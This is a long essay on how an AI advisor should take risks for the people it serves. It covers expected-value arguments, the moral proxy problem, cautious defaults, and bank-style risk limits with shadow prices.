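In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. Samuelson replied with a theorem that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse any series of such bets. The proof works backwards from the last bet, like the miser's refusals.

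Samuelson thought his colleague was confusing taking more bets with dividing one bet into smaller ones. Taking 100 bets instead of one raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets a hundredth of the size, each winning $2 or losing $1, which would keep the largest loss at $100 and make any loss very unlikely. The package above divides the coin bet this way. The principal with logarithmic utility benefits even without a package, because they value each small bet at about $99 more than declining it.

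Samuelson also warned against choosing whatever will probably leave you better off. By that rule, one should accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would or could do. Defenders of expected value should therefore not rely only on how often a policy comes out ahead. They can also point to the low risk of large losses, since the 100-bet package has less than a 0.1% chance of losing more than $5,000.

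Rabin's calibration theorem, illustrated earlier by the $100 and $110 example, gives expected-utility maximisers another reason to accept small bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth, because each extra dollar matters less to them. If losing their first $10 takes away one unit of utility, gaining $11 adds at most one unit. Since they would refuse the bet again after gaining $11, the next $11 adds at most 10/11 of a unit, and each further $11 adds at most 10/11 of the limit for the one before. Even an endless series of these gains adds at most 11 units. The same reasoning applied to losses shows that losing $100 takes away at least 12.2 units, which is more than any gain could add, so this person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 however large the prize.

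Since nobody reasonable is that cautious, someone whose caution comes only from a curved utility function should be close to risk-neutral about small sums. An advisor that maximises expected money on small purchases and minor bets will therefore rarely choose wrongly for such a principal.

### Where the averaging fails

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that repetition sometimes makes caution irrelevant to large choices too. If one option has a higher expected value than another, a principal with any continuous risk function will prefer it once both are independently repeated enough times. The same holds for most cautious utility functions. An exception is the kind that makes a person equally wary of a given bet however rich they become. Such a person will never start to prefer the gamble that expected value recommends, however many times it is repeated.

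A risk-averse donor may need a very large number of repetitions before preferring the gamble with the higher expected value. Wilkinson compares a $50 donation that cures one person of blindness for certain with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people, which is slightly better on average. A donor whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the gamble only if the choice is repeated more than 2,540 times. For a donor with the risk function r(p) = p squared, Wilkinson gives a figure of 11. This must be too low, because eleven gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, while eleven safe donations cure eleven people. Buchak's formula gives roughly 320,000 repetitions, far more than one donor could make.

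Some choices do not repeat. Wilkinson's examples include choosing a career and Truman's decision about using nuclear weapons against Japan. A defender of expected value can answer that a one-off choice still comes alongside many other risky choices, and Wilkinson proves that with enough of these, most cautious people will also choose the option with the higher expected value. But for any fixed number of other choices, they will again reject that option if the stakes are high enough. For example, the miser who has taken the 100-bet package still refuses the original coin bet, because adding it would lower the value of their position from about $107,200 to about $93,600.

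Repetition can also make matters worse when losses reduce what a person has left to bet. The coin bet wins 60% of the principal's wealth or loses 40%. Suppose the principal starts with $100,000 and an advisor accepts this bet 100 times in a row, each time with the principal's whole fortune at stake. The average outcome grows by 10% a round and reaches about $1.4 billion. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so 50 heads and 50 tails leave the principal with about $13,000. The principal ends up poorer about 69% of the time, and a few extremely lucky runs account for the high average.

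In 1956, John Kelly published a formula for the constant fraction of their wealth a gambler should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. Here the formula gives a sixth, instead of 40%. With 50 heads and 50 tails, betting a sixth each time turns $100,000 into about $770,000. Someone with logarithmic utility would choose the same fraction. So when gains and losses compound, moderate caution works better in the long run, and someone who has lost everything cannot bet again.

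### Caution that defeats the principal's aims

Retirement saving seems to be a clear case where caution harms the saver. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that most people, if choosing their own investments, would plausibly pick government bonds or certificates of deposit over shares. Someone who always chooses the safe option will very likely end up with much less than someone who also holds riskier investments. An advisor that deferred to this investor's caution each year could leave them with a poorer retirement than they wanted.

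*The Economist*'s *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* applies Samuelson's objection to long-term investing as well. It notes that more bets are less risky only on a naive reading of the law of large numbers. Each extra year in shares is another bet with all the savings. Suppose shares return 7% a year on average with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, independently each year, and a safe asset returns 2%. Shares then do worse than the safe asset about 41% of the time over one year and about 11% of the time over thirty. But the worst shortfalls grow with time. Starting from $100,000, an investor unlucky enough to get a 1-in-100 result is about $29,000 behind the safe asset after one year and about $111,000 behind after thirty.

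Whether the investor should hold shares therefore still depends on their risk attitude, but the advisor should ask how they feel about the range of sums they might retire on instead of this year's return. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an investor can be cautious about both, in which case following one preference may mean going against the other. An advisor that explains the conflict and asks which matters more is still deferring to the investor. It would be overriding them only if it bought the shares after they had understood the thirty-year figures and still said no.

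Companies have a similar problem with their managers. The economist Richard Thaler asked 23 executives from one company whether they would take on a project with an even chance of earning $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes. Their chief executive wanted all 23 projects. If the projects are independent, together they earn $11.5 million on average and have less than a 5% chance of losing money overall.

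Yet each executive had reason to refuse, because a success might bring a small bonus and a failure might get them fired. An AI advisor that copied each executive's risk attitude would repeat the company's mistake 23 times. But the projects use the company's money, and on most views the company is the principal. The advisor should then follow the company's risk attitude, which favours accepting the projects. The example supports maximising expected value for this company, but it gives no reason to ignore a principal's risk attitude once we know who the principal is.

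### The moral proxy problem

It is often unclear whom an artificial agent is acting for. In a 2022 chapter, Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might be acting for low-level agents, such as its owner or the driver in whose place it makes the decision. Or it might be acting for high-level agents, such as designers, distributors and regulators, who can decide how thousands of cars behave at once.

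Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, going to the second accident has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives saved. But many human coordinators would send the team to the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the centre stands in for a human coordinator, its designers should let it be cautious too.

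A designer who has to settle 100 such cases in advance faces a different choice. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks choosing the first policy would be unreasonably cautious. The coordinator and the designer can reach opposite conclusions about the same accident without either being inconsistent, because only the designer is choosing for all 100 cases.

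In her other example, a self-driving car approaches someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane causes 300 deaths on average. Changing lanes causes 200 on average, and has only about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250.

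The larger view favours the risky option less decisively when its advantage is small. Thoma considers a second accident where the chance of saving three people is only 34%, so the expected number saved is 1.02. Over 100 cases, always going there would still save fewer people than the safe policy about 46% of the time. A designer could reasonably choose caution unless the system would handle far more cases.

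Users and designers can sometimes agree on a common setting. If every owner chose a selfish setting for their car, they might all be worse off than under a shared, more considerate one, so each has a self-interested reason to accept a rule. In Thoma's examples, however, the risks are independent, so the odds in a cautious owner's own choice are the same whatever other cars do. The owner therefore gains nothing in that choice from a rule that makes every car risk-neutral.

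Thoma points out in favour of the low-level answer that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that a liberal society often handles such disagreements by letting individuals decide. Users also live with the consequences, since they may watch the accident happen and feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. But under this answer, designers would knowingly release cautious cars that almost certainly kill more people in total.

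The high-level answer avoids those deaths and fits the fact that designers make the choice for every car at once. Another reason to favour it is that luck determines which few owners' cars end up in such an emergency, so it seems unfair to blame those owners and not the others who bought the same car. But under this answer, companies and governments control decisions that individuals used to make, and some of those decisions will go against what a thoughtful person would have done on the spot.

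Thoma argues that sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't settle how the machine should choose, because designers have to frame the decision as either one case or many before they can program an answer. Sharing the blame afterwards also seems unfair if the choice made sense from only one of the two positions. She observes that the standard way of building artificial agents, which is to specify a goal and maximise its expected achievement, already implicitly takes the high-level position. In a shorter piece for the London School of Economics, she calls the choice between the two positions a hard one and suggests that the right answer may vary with the context.

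Whether an AI advisor should maximise total expected value depends largely on who bears the losses. A regulator can reasonably care about the total number of lives that a rescue service saves. But if 100 misers each have $100,000 and an advisor accepts an independent coin bet for each of them, together they gain $1 million on average and have less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. The developer may be pleased with that record, but about 50 of the misers lose $40,000 each, and the winners' gains don't help them. If the misers agreed beforehand to share the results equally, each would in effect hold an equal share of all 100 bets and would want the advisor to accept. Without such an agreement, a losing miser would not see the total gain as a reason for the advisor to accept the bet.

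The averaging also requires independent bets, which Thoma assumes in her examples. Whether one pedestrian stumbles has little to do with whether another does. But copies of one AI system share a model, so an error that inflates the modelled value of one option will probably inflate the modelled value of similar options for other users. In the extreme case, all 100 small bets depend on the same coin toss, and the package is equivalent to the original coin bet.

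Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two of the 100 small bets raises the chance of losing money from under 2% to roughly a quarter, and adding more bets barely lowers that chance. At a correlation of about 0.12, the miser refuses the package. The average gain is still $10,000, so someone already risk-neutral has no reason to object, but the argument from repetition was meant to persuade people who aren't risk-neutral.

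## When someone other than the principal should set the risk standard

An advisor cannot always settle how much risk is acceptable by deferring to one person. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger cannot ask how cautious the stranger is. An advisor managing a couple's savings cannot follow both partners' preferences if one is much more cautious than the other. Even a principal with a clear preference may want to take a risk whose losses would fall on someone else.

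### When nobody knows the risk attitude

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give the acquaintance ice, because you don't know that they would take the risk. Buchak would criticise you for applying heat even if it worked, and even if the acquaintance would have chosen it.

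Buchak's rule is to use the person's own risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Some attitudes are consistent but not reasonable. Someone who never drives anywhere for fear of an accident may satisfy every axiom of Buchak's theory, but gives the worst case too much weight. So under her rule, you should apply the heat if a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

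Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak thinks it reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half (r(0.5) = 1/6 in her formula), but not much more than that. With that weighting, the coin bet is worth about $76,700, less than the $85,000 it is worth to the miser. An advisor who knew nothing about the principal could accept a possible loss of $40,000 on a fair coin only if the possible win were at least $200,000.

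The default is therefore very cautious, but it allows some risk. Suppose the unconscious stranger may have caseopathy, and the doctor uses the earlier ratings of 100, 80 and 0. If r(p) is a power of p with r(1/2) = 1/6, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of caseopathy is above about 8%. A risk-neutral doctor would treat only if the chance were above 20%.

Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we may choose an option for them if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote an example from her later work, in which she drives a carpool and finds that the back seatbelts are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time.

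Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes reasonably object to a cautious choice. A risk-tolerant client whose financial planner invests too cautiously loses a chance at gains they wanted, and future income is the same kind of good as past income. They compare choosing a default to choosing between two tuberculosis tests, one that misses more real cases and one that gives more false positives. Someone has to judge which error is worse. Assuming that it is worse to expose people to losses than to deprive them of gains is already cautious, so the developer who picks the default is applying its own risk attitude.

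Thoma makes the related point in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Buchak's 2017 article does not explain why we may err towards caution but not towards boldness. Buchak later suggested that choosing for one person under risk resembles dividing goods among several people. An acquaintance who might have either a pulled muscle or a spasm is like two claimants, and the worse-off one has the stronger claim. But Thoma replies that the same reasoning seems to justify caution even when we know that the person is bold, a case in which Buchak's rule requires us to defer to them.

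In a July 2026 conference talk, Buchak (2026) again argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. She now derives from this connection a general schema that applies whether or not the person's attitude to risk is known, and that can be filled in several ways. Thoma's objection bears on how the schema treats someone known to be bold, because deferring to that person's attitude requires overriding any priority for their worst-off possible self.

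Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, gives another objection to the cautious default. Suppose a life needs a score of 50 to be minimally decent. One option leaves a person at 30 for certain. The other gives them a 35% chance of 60 and a 65% chance of 10, for an expected score of 27.5. A risk-neutral advisor and a cautious one would both choose the first option, even though it guarantees the person a life below the minimum. Hecht argues that we may sometimes choose the gamble for someone else, provided they could accept our justification whatever the outcome, and that this condition is easier to meet when they are vulnerable and all their options are bad.

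Julian Jonker draws the opposite conclusion from vulnerability, arguing that it gives policymakers in fields such as development aid especially strong reasons for caution. The two views fit different cases. A family that would go hungry after one failed harvest has something to protect, but the person in the example above has already fallen below the minimum and can get back above it only by gambling. An advisor that knows a principal's circumstances but not their risk attitude can often tell the two cases apart, whereas a single cautious default would treat them alike.

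Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about regulating therapeutic uses of AI, proposes defaults for policymakers who don't know patients' risk attitudes. For a rare decision, they may use any reasonable attitude if it affects few people, but must avoid risk if it affects many. For a decision that recurs often, they must maximise expected utility. A widely used AI advisor makes most kinds of decision very often, so this rule would make it risk-neutral towards every user it knows nothing about. This raises the same problem as the case of the 100 misers, where a good overall record did not help those who lost $40,000.

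### When principals disagree

If a miser and a gambler share a bank account holding $100,000, an advisor offered the coin bet has to find a compromise. Richard Pettigrew, whose proposal Mogensen discusses, would average the risk functions of the people affected and give more weight to the more cautious ones. Suppose the miser's risk function is r(p) = p² and the gambler's is r(p) = √p. With equal weights, the bet is worth about $107,900 to the pair, so the advisor accepts. If the miser gets three-quarters of the weight, it is worth about $96,400, and the advisor declines. The decision changes when the miser's weight passes about two-thirds, and neither person's preferences determine what that weight should be.

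Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that the problem can get worse when both people want the same thing. Suppose the miser and the gambler now have separate accounts, and the advisor must choose between two plans whose results depend on one toss of a fair coin.

| | Miser: heads / tails | Worth to the miser | Gambler: heads / tails | Worth to the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $50,000 / $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 / $0 | $70,700 |
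| Plan B | $101,000 / $1,000 | $26,000 | $51,000 / $51,000 | $51,000 |

The miser and the gambler both prefer Plan A, which gives the miser certainty and the gambler a gamble. But Plan B pays more in total however the coin lands, $152,000 instead of $150,000 on heads and $52,000 instead of $50,000 on tails. Plan A doesn't share the money more fairly either, since under Plan B the richer and the poorer person each get $1,000 more than their counterparts under Plan A. Anyone who doesn't care which of the two gets which sum should therefore be certain that Plan B will turn out better, yet an advisor who respects what both people want has to choose Plan A.

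If the miser and the gambler can trade results, the advisor can resolve the conflict by choosing Plan B and swapping their places. The miser then receives $51,000 for certain, the gambler receives either $101,000 or $1,000, and both do better than under Plan A whatever happens. The conflict remains where nobody can trade results, as with health or years of life.

Plan B would rank first under Pettigrew's method without the swap, because the method applies the averaged risk function to the total and Plan B always has the larger total. Pettigrew accepts this kind of result, arguing that someone who aims at the most good cannot prefer an option that is certain to produce less. Mogensen argues that nobody can defend choosing Plan B as a way of respecting people's risk attitudes, because it goes against the preference of every person whose attitude is at stake. He does not claim that the choice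 would be wrong.

In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), a reply to Blessenohl, Pietro Cibinel looks for a way to keep deferring by considering the complaints that people could make about the choice. A miser left with $1,000 under Plan B can say that they never wanted to gamble. A gambler left with nothing under Plan A has a weaker complaint, because they preferred that plan. If such complaints count, the final sums are not all that matters, and Plan B is no longer certain to turn out better.

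Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, shows that deferring to people's own attitudes to risk means giving up the view that only welfare matters. Suppose two ill people can each have a partial recovery for certain, worth 5 units of welfare, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets a full recovery worth 10 and which gets nothing. Deferring to them makes the two partial recoveries the better result if both are cautious, and the one full recovery better if both like risk, although the welfare levels are the same in either case. But Cibinel proves that the alternatives either fail to respect the value of welfare in an important way or, in choices that involve no risk, give some people's welfare priority because of how those people feel about risk.

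When an AI advisor has two principals and the stakes are money, trades such as the swap will often be available. When they aren't, someone has to tell the advisor whether to serve each person's wishes or the group's total, because Blessenohl's result shows that it can't always do both.

### People who do not exist yet

Choices about the distant future affect many people whose attitudes to risk nobody can know. Buchak concludes that such choices should be very cautious, so she defends climate policies close to those the precautionary principle would recommend. Pettigrew applies a version of her principle to human survival, which could turn out very well or very badly. In a simplified model with seemingly reasonable numbers, he finds that someone who wants to maximise total welfare and is this cautious about risk should favour voluntary human extinction. He takes this as a reason to distrust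 such calculations.

Mogensen objects that respect for people's risk attitudes cannot support either conclusion. Respecting them means working out what a gamble is worth to each person, as the miser and the gambler would want, and only then combining the results. But a gamble has no definite worth to someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, because that person has no level of welfare in the others. Entering zero for those outcomes would imply that people who never exist have a level of welfare, which Mogensen finds incredible. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future.

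A more ingenious repair first works out what the gamble is worth to each person, assuming that their population exists. It then adds up these values within each possible population and applies the risk function across the populations. In the working paper behind the article, Mogensen (2022) gives a counterexample that he credits to Tim Williamson. A gamble has three equally likely results with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10, and a different set of people exists in each. With r(p) = p squared, it scores about 6.7. Now add one person with a welfare of 1 to the third result, so that the second and third results contain the same people. The method then treats those two results as one population and discounts each person's welfare because it is uncertain. The score falls to about 4.6, even though the only change was to add a life worth living.

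The objection doesn't apply to the sore shoulder example, because the acquaintance exists whichever treatment you choose. It also doesn't rule out other reasons to be cautious about the climate.

### When the losses fall on others

A principal's caution about their own losses does little to protect anyone else. Suppose the miser owns a business and can pass $30,000 of the coin bet's $40,000 loss on to its customers. The miser now ends up with $90,000 or $160,000, values this at $107,500, and accepts. On average, the bet still gains $10,000 in total, but the miser gains $25,000 and the customers lose $15,000. A deferential advisor and one that maximises total expected value would both take the bet without asking the customers.

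Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger in a self-driving car who hates being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. It then recklessly endangers everyone else on the road because it is following the passenger's own aversion to risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to these other people, and can meet some of them by restricting the risk attitudes their systems adopt. Some harms are harder to trace to any one decision. If many AI agents bid for flats or shares more boldly than most people would, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago traffic moving at 20 miles an hour over the limit, which makes driving slowly dangerous. If a few companies set the risk attitudes of most agents, there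 may also be little democratic oversight of what those agents decide.

Developers also owe users a duty of care, meaning they must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness, such as driving with brakes you know are bad, from negligence, such as never having the brakes checked. To avoid negligence, a developer has to test how its system behaves with different risk attitudes, over short and long periods, and tell users the results. Whether an unwanted risk is itself a harm depends on the earlier question of whether caution is a means or an end.

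Users who have that information take on some of the responsibility when they choose a setting. It is less clear whether a developer should offer every setting. On its most risk-tolerant setting, a financial assistant might put a client's entire savings into lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers may have paternalistic reasons to refuse, as a carmaker might limit a car's top speed. They acknowledge that this is controversial and offer no general test for when a setting becomes reckless.

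In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. It also asks Claude to consider, when judging a possible harm, whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. By that standard, the lottery tickets are a harder case than the miser's customers, who did not consent to the risk.

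The person who sets the risk standard may not be the one who takes the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the test driver believed it was working. Investigators found that the probable cause was the driver being distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

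A developer who expects to be held responsible for bad outcomes might want its advisor to be more cautious than the people it serves. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, thinks such caution is reasonable for anyone who decides on behalf of others, even if those others are fully informed and ideally rational. For example, if someone finds an even chance of 16 or 4 exactly as good as a certain 10, a moderately cautious planner using Bovens's formula could value that gamble at 9, and so give the person a certain 9.5 even though they would prefer the gamble.

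Bovens argues that good people can accept losing a gamble they took for themselves, but find it harder to live with losing one they took for someone else. A planner may therefore be more cautious than the person they are planning for, and say that they cannot have such a loss happen "on my watch". Bovens considers this extra caution permitted but not required, so a planner who follows the person's own attitude to risk does nothing wrong.

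Thoma sees two difficulties. If the planner's distress counts as one of the bad outcomes, the planner is no longer choosing purely for the other person. If the distress instead shows that whoever decides may choose the risk attitude, it is unclear why the planner may be more cautious but not bolder. Someone in Hecht's position could say just as sincerely that they cannot be responsible for a person losing their only chance of a decent life.

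The argument also does not fit AI well. Bovens appeals to what a good person feels after losing someone else's gamble, and a developer with a million users will not feel each loss that way. The developer is more likely to be cautious to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, which gives users no reason to accept worse prospects. A developer that makes its advisor more cautious for such reasons should at least say so, because a principal who believes the advisor is following their own risk attitude has no reason to look for a less cautious advisor.

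## The banking model: risk limits set in advance

An advisor that defers to its principal, maximises expected value or applies someone else's standard has to use some risk attitude in every choice it makes. In a bank, by contrast, traders and lenders look for the most profitable business they can find within limits the board of directors has already set. An AI advisor could work the same way. The principal would decide in advance how much they are prepared to lose, and the advisor would look for the highest expected value within that limit, without needing to know the principal's risk function or how sharply their utility curve bends.

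### From risk capacity to risk limits

The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) describes how a bank should set risk limits in advance. The Board, an international body that monitors the financial system for the G20 governments, had concluded in 2011 that few institutions had a risk appetite framework that both they and their supervisors could measure and act on.

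The first step is to work out risk capacity. A gambler who has $100,000 and owes $70,000 in tax next month can afford to lose $30,000. A bank's risk capacity depends partly on the capital and cash that regulators require it to keep.

The next step is to choose a risk appetite, the amount and types of risk to take within that capacity. The gambler might choose $20,000. The tax bill determines the gambler's capacity, but appetite is a decision, and someone else with the same bill could choose $5,000.

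The institution then writes down its risk appetite. The statement gives figures, such as a maximum loss, and the reasons for taking some risks and avoiding others. It also covers risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to reputation, and records the assumptions behind the business plan.

Risk limits divide the total among business units and types of risk. The gambler might allow $15,000 of possible losses on shares and $5,000 on wagers. The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be simple, measurable and regularly monitored, and warns against merely copying competitors or adopting the regulatory minimum. Whoever sets the limits also has to consider which losses might happen at the same time.

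Finally, the institution measures its risk profile, meaning its exposure at a given moment, and compares it with the limits and the appetite. If the gambler could currently lose $12,000 on shares and $5,000 on wagers, the profile is $17,000, and the share limit has $3,000 unused. With approval from higher management, a bank can move unused room to another unit without changing its overall appetite.

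The chief executive draws up the risk appetite with the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, and the board approves it. The same three executives turn it into limits for each business line. The heads of the business lines are accountable for the risks their units take. They must not interfere with the chief risk officer, who independently monitors the limits and reports serious breaches to the board and the chief executive. The chief financial officer builds the risk appetite into budgets and pay. Internal auditors or other independent assessors check whether the arrangement works.

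According to Danske Bank's *Risk Management 2025*, its risk and compliance units can veto any business decision that falls outside the risk tolerance set by the board, and its head of internal audit reports directly to the board. According to the *Risk management report* (2026) of Capitec, a South African bank, its internal auditors give a yearly opinion on how far the bank has kept its material risks within the approved appetite.

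If the principal is like a bank's board, an AI advisor is like a business line. But an advisor that also estimates how much each option could lose is doing the chief risk officer's job on its own recommendations. By the banks' reasoning, a separate person or program should measure the exposure and compare it with the limit. Capitec recently moved model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty model, into its top tier of risks because so much of its business depends on models.

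### Limits that banks publish

Investec's *Risk and governance report 2024* (2024) gives the British and South African bank's limits and targets alongside its actual positions. The figures below are for Investec plc, the British side, at 31 March 2024, except the cash position, which covers the whole group. Value at risk here means the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in twenty. The core capital ratio is core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

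| Measure | Limit or target | Position |
|---|---|---|
| One-day value at risk from trading | Below £3.5 million | £0.2 million |
| Loans to one borrower or connected group | £120 million | Within the limit |
| Unlisted investments, as a share of core capital | Below 30% | 11.0% |
| Cash and near cash, as a share of customer deposits | At least 25% | 41.4% |
| Core capital ratio | Above 10% | 12.4% |

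By March 2026 the core capital ratio had risen to 13.0%, according to Investec (2026).

A board can also decide that its bank is being too careful. Nedbank's *Pillar 3 Risk and Capital Management Report* (2026) put its core capital ratio at 12.6% in June 2026, above the board's target range of 11% to 12%. The ratio was also above the range in 2025, and Nedbank (2025) reported spending R2.4 billion that year on share buybacks, which return capital to shareholders.

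Investec's traders were using about 6% of their £3.5 million value-at-risk limit. The bank explains that it trades mainly to serve clients and has little appetite for betting its own money, so the limit is a backstop rather than a target. An AI advisor given only the limit and told to maximise expected value would use all of it if it could find enough favourable bets. The advisor therefore also needs the part of the risk appetite statement that explains what the limit is for.

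### The price of a limit

In mathematical terms, the advisor's task is constrained optimisation, which means finding the best option among those that satisfy a condition. Suppose the principal with $100,000 can take any share of the coin bet, which wins $60,000 or loses $40,000, and caps the possible loss at $20,000. If f is the share taken, the advisor has to

maximise 10,000 × f, subject to 40,000 × f ≤ 20,000 and 0 ≤ f ≤ 1

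The answer is f = 1/2. The advisor takes half the bet, which wins $30,000 or loses $20,000, for an expected gain of $5,000.

If the principal allowed one more dollar of loss, the advisor could take another 1/40,000 of the bet and expect another 25 cents. Economists call this expected gain the shadow price of the limit. It stays at 25 cents until the limit reaches $40,000, then drops to zero because there is no more of the bet to take.

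The advisor should report this price because it shows the principal how much expected gain they could add by loosening the limit slightly. The expected gain of $5,000 doesn't show this, since it would be the same if the limit made no difference. The advisor can calculate the price without knowing the principal's attitude to risk, and the principal can then judge whether keeping the limit is worth it.

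Principals will respond differently to the same price. The one with logarithmic utility would raise a low ceiling to about $16,700 and stop there, because above that, 25 cents no longer compensates for the extra risk. The miser would want at least a dollar of expected gain for each dollar at stake on a fair coin, so would leave the ceiling at zero.

Shadow prices also help a principal divide one risk appetite among several activities. If another dollar of permitted loss would add 25 cents of expected gain in one account and 10 cents in another, moving $1,000 of the limit from the second to the first adds $150 without changing the most the principal can lose.

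The price is only as accurate as the advisor's model. If the true chance of heads is 45%, each extra dollar of permitted loss earns 12.5 cents on average, and at 40% it earns nothing. The ceiling does not depend on the model's estimate of the odds, because half the bet can lose at most $20,000 whatever the coin's true odds.

### Limits and penalties

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the expected value for each dollar of possible loss. This gives the principal much less control than a fixed ceiling, because no penalty of this kind reliably makes the advisor stop at the $20,000 possible loss that the principal was willing to accept. With a penalty of 20 cents per dollar, the coin bet scores $10,000 − $8,000 = $2,000, and the advisor takes all of it. With a penalty of 30 cents, it scores −$2,000, and the advisor takes none. At exactly 25 cents, every share scores zero, so the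 advisor has no reason to stop at half.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, find the same all-or-nothing behaviour in a curved example from machine learning. The best solution ignores the requirement completely when the penalty is below a certain level, but above that level it satisfies the requirement with far more margin than necessary, which greatly reduces performance. They therefore argue that developers should train models under explicit constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

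A large enough expected gain also outweighs any fixed penalty. With a penalty of 50 cents per dollar, the advisor refuses the original coin bet. If heads paid $120,000, however, the bet would gain $40,000 on average against a penalty of $20,000, and the advisor would stake the full $40,000. Under the ceiling, it would still risk only $20,000. The difference between a penalty and a ceiling matters most when the advisor overestimates an option's value, because that error can outweigh a penalty but cannot change a ceiling on the largest possible loss. Investec treats its cash reserves as this kind of limit, writing that maintaining them "takes precedence over profitability".

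Penalties are also hard to set. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to equal zero. Finding a penalty that came close enough to this limit took seven full training runs, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can do it in one. During training, that method adjusts the penalty toward the shadow price, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare.

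They also worry about accountability. Anyone can check whether a possible loss exceeds $20,000, and raising that figure is a visible decision. Reducing a penalty from 30 cents to 20 cents relaxes the requirement just as much, but it can look like routine tuning. In their example, developers want a language model that gives no unsafe answers, but under a penalty it can still give a few if they make it slightly more helpful.

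A designer can come closer to a true limit by penalising only the excess over $20,000, in proportion to its square. The coin-bet advisor then exceeds the ceiling by the shadow price divided by twice the penalty's weight, so the excess is largest when breaking the limit is most profitable. A weight of 0.0001 leads to an excess of $1,250 and a weight of 0.001 to one of $125, but no finite weight removes it. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) notes that very large weights make the calculation unstable, and that moderate ones work well when the multiplier (the shadow price) is small.

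Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit softer preferences. They also acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. A principal who wants a firm ceiling should therefore not rely on training alone, and could add a separate check that blocks any bet that could lose more than $20,000.

### Choosing what to measure

A ceiling on the largest possible loss does not account for how likely that loss is. The earlier package consisted of 100 small coin bets, each winning $600 or losing $400. The advisor can take only 50 of them under a $20,000 ceiling, for an expected gain of $5,000. Half of the single coin bet has the same expected gain and the same largest loss. But it has a 50% chance of losing $20,000, while the chance of losing that much on the 50 small bets is less than one in a quadrillion.

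Banks therefore also use measures that take probability into account. The 95% value at risk is the loss an option exceeds at most 5% of the time. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average result across the worst 5% of cases. For the full package of 100 bets, even a 1-in-20 bad result is a gain of about $2,000, so value at risk shows no loss. The expected shortfall is only about $270. A principal with a $20,000 limit on either measure could take the full package.

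Both measures can fail to reflect the risk of a disastrous loss. For example, two hypothetical options each offer a high probability of a small gain but otherwise lose the principal's entire $100,000.

| Option | Expected gain | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the coin bet | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 96% chance of gaining $5,000, 4% chance of losing everything | $800 | No loss | $79,000 | $100,000 |
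| 99% chance of gaining $2,000, 1% chance of losing everything | $980 | No loss | $18,400 | $100,000 |

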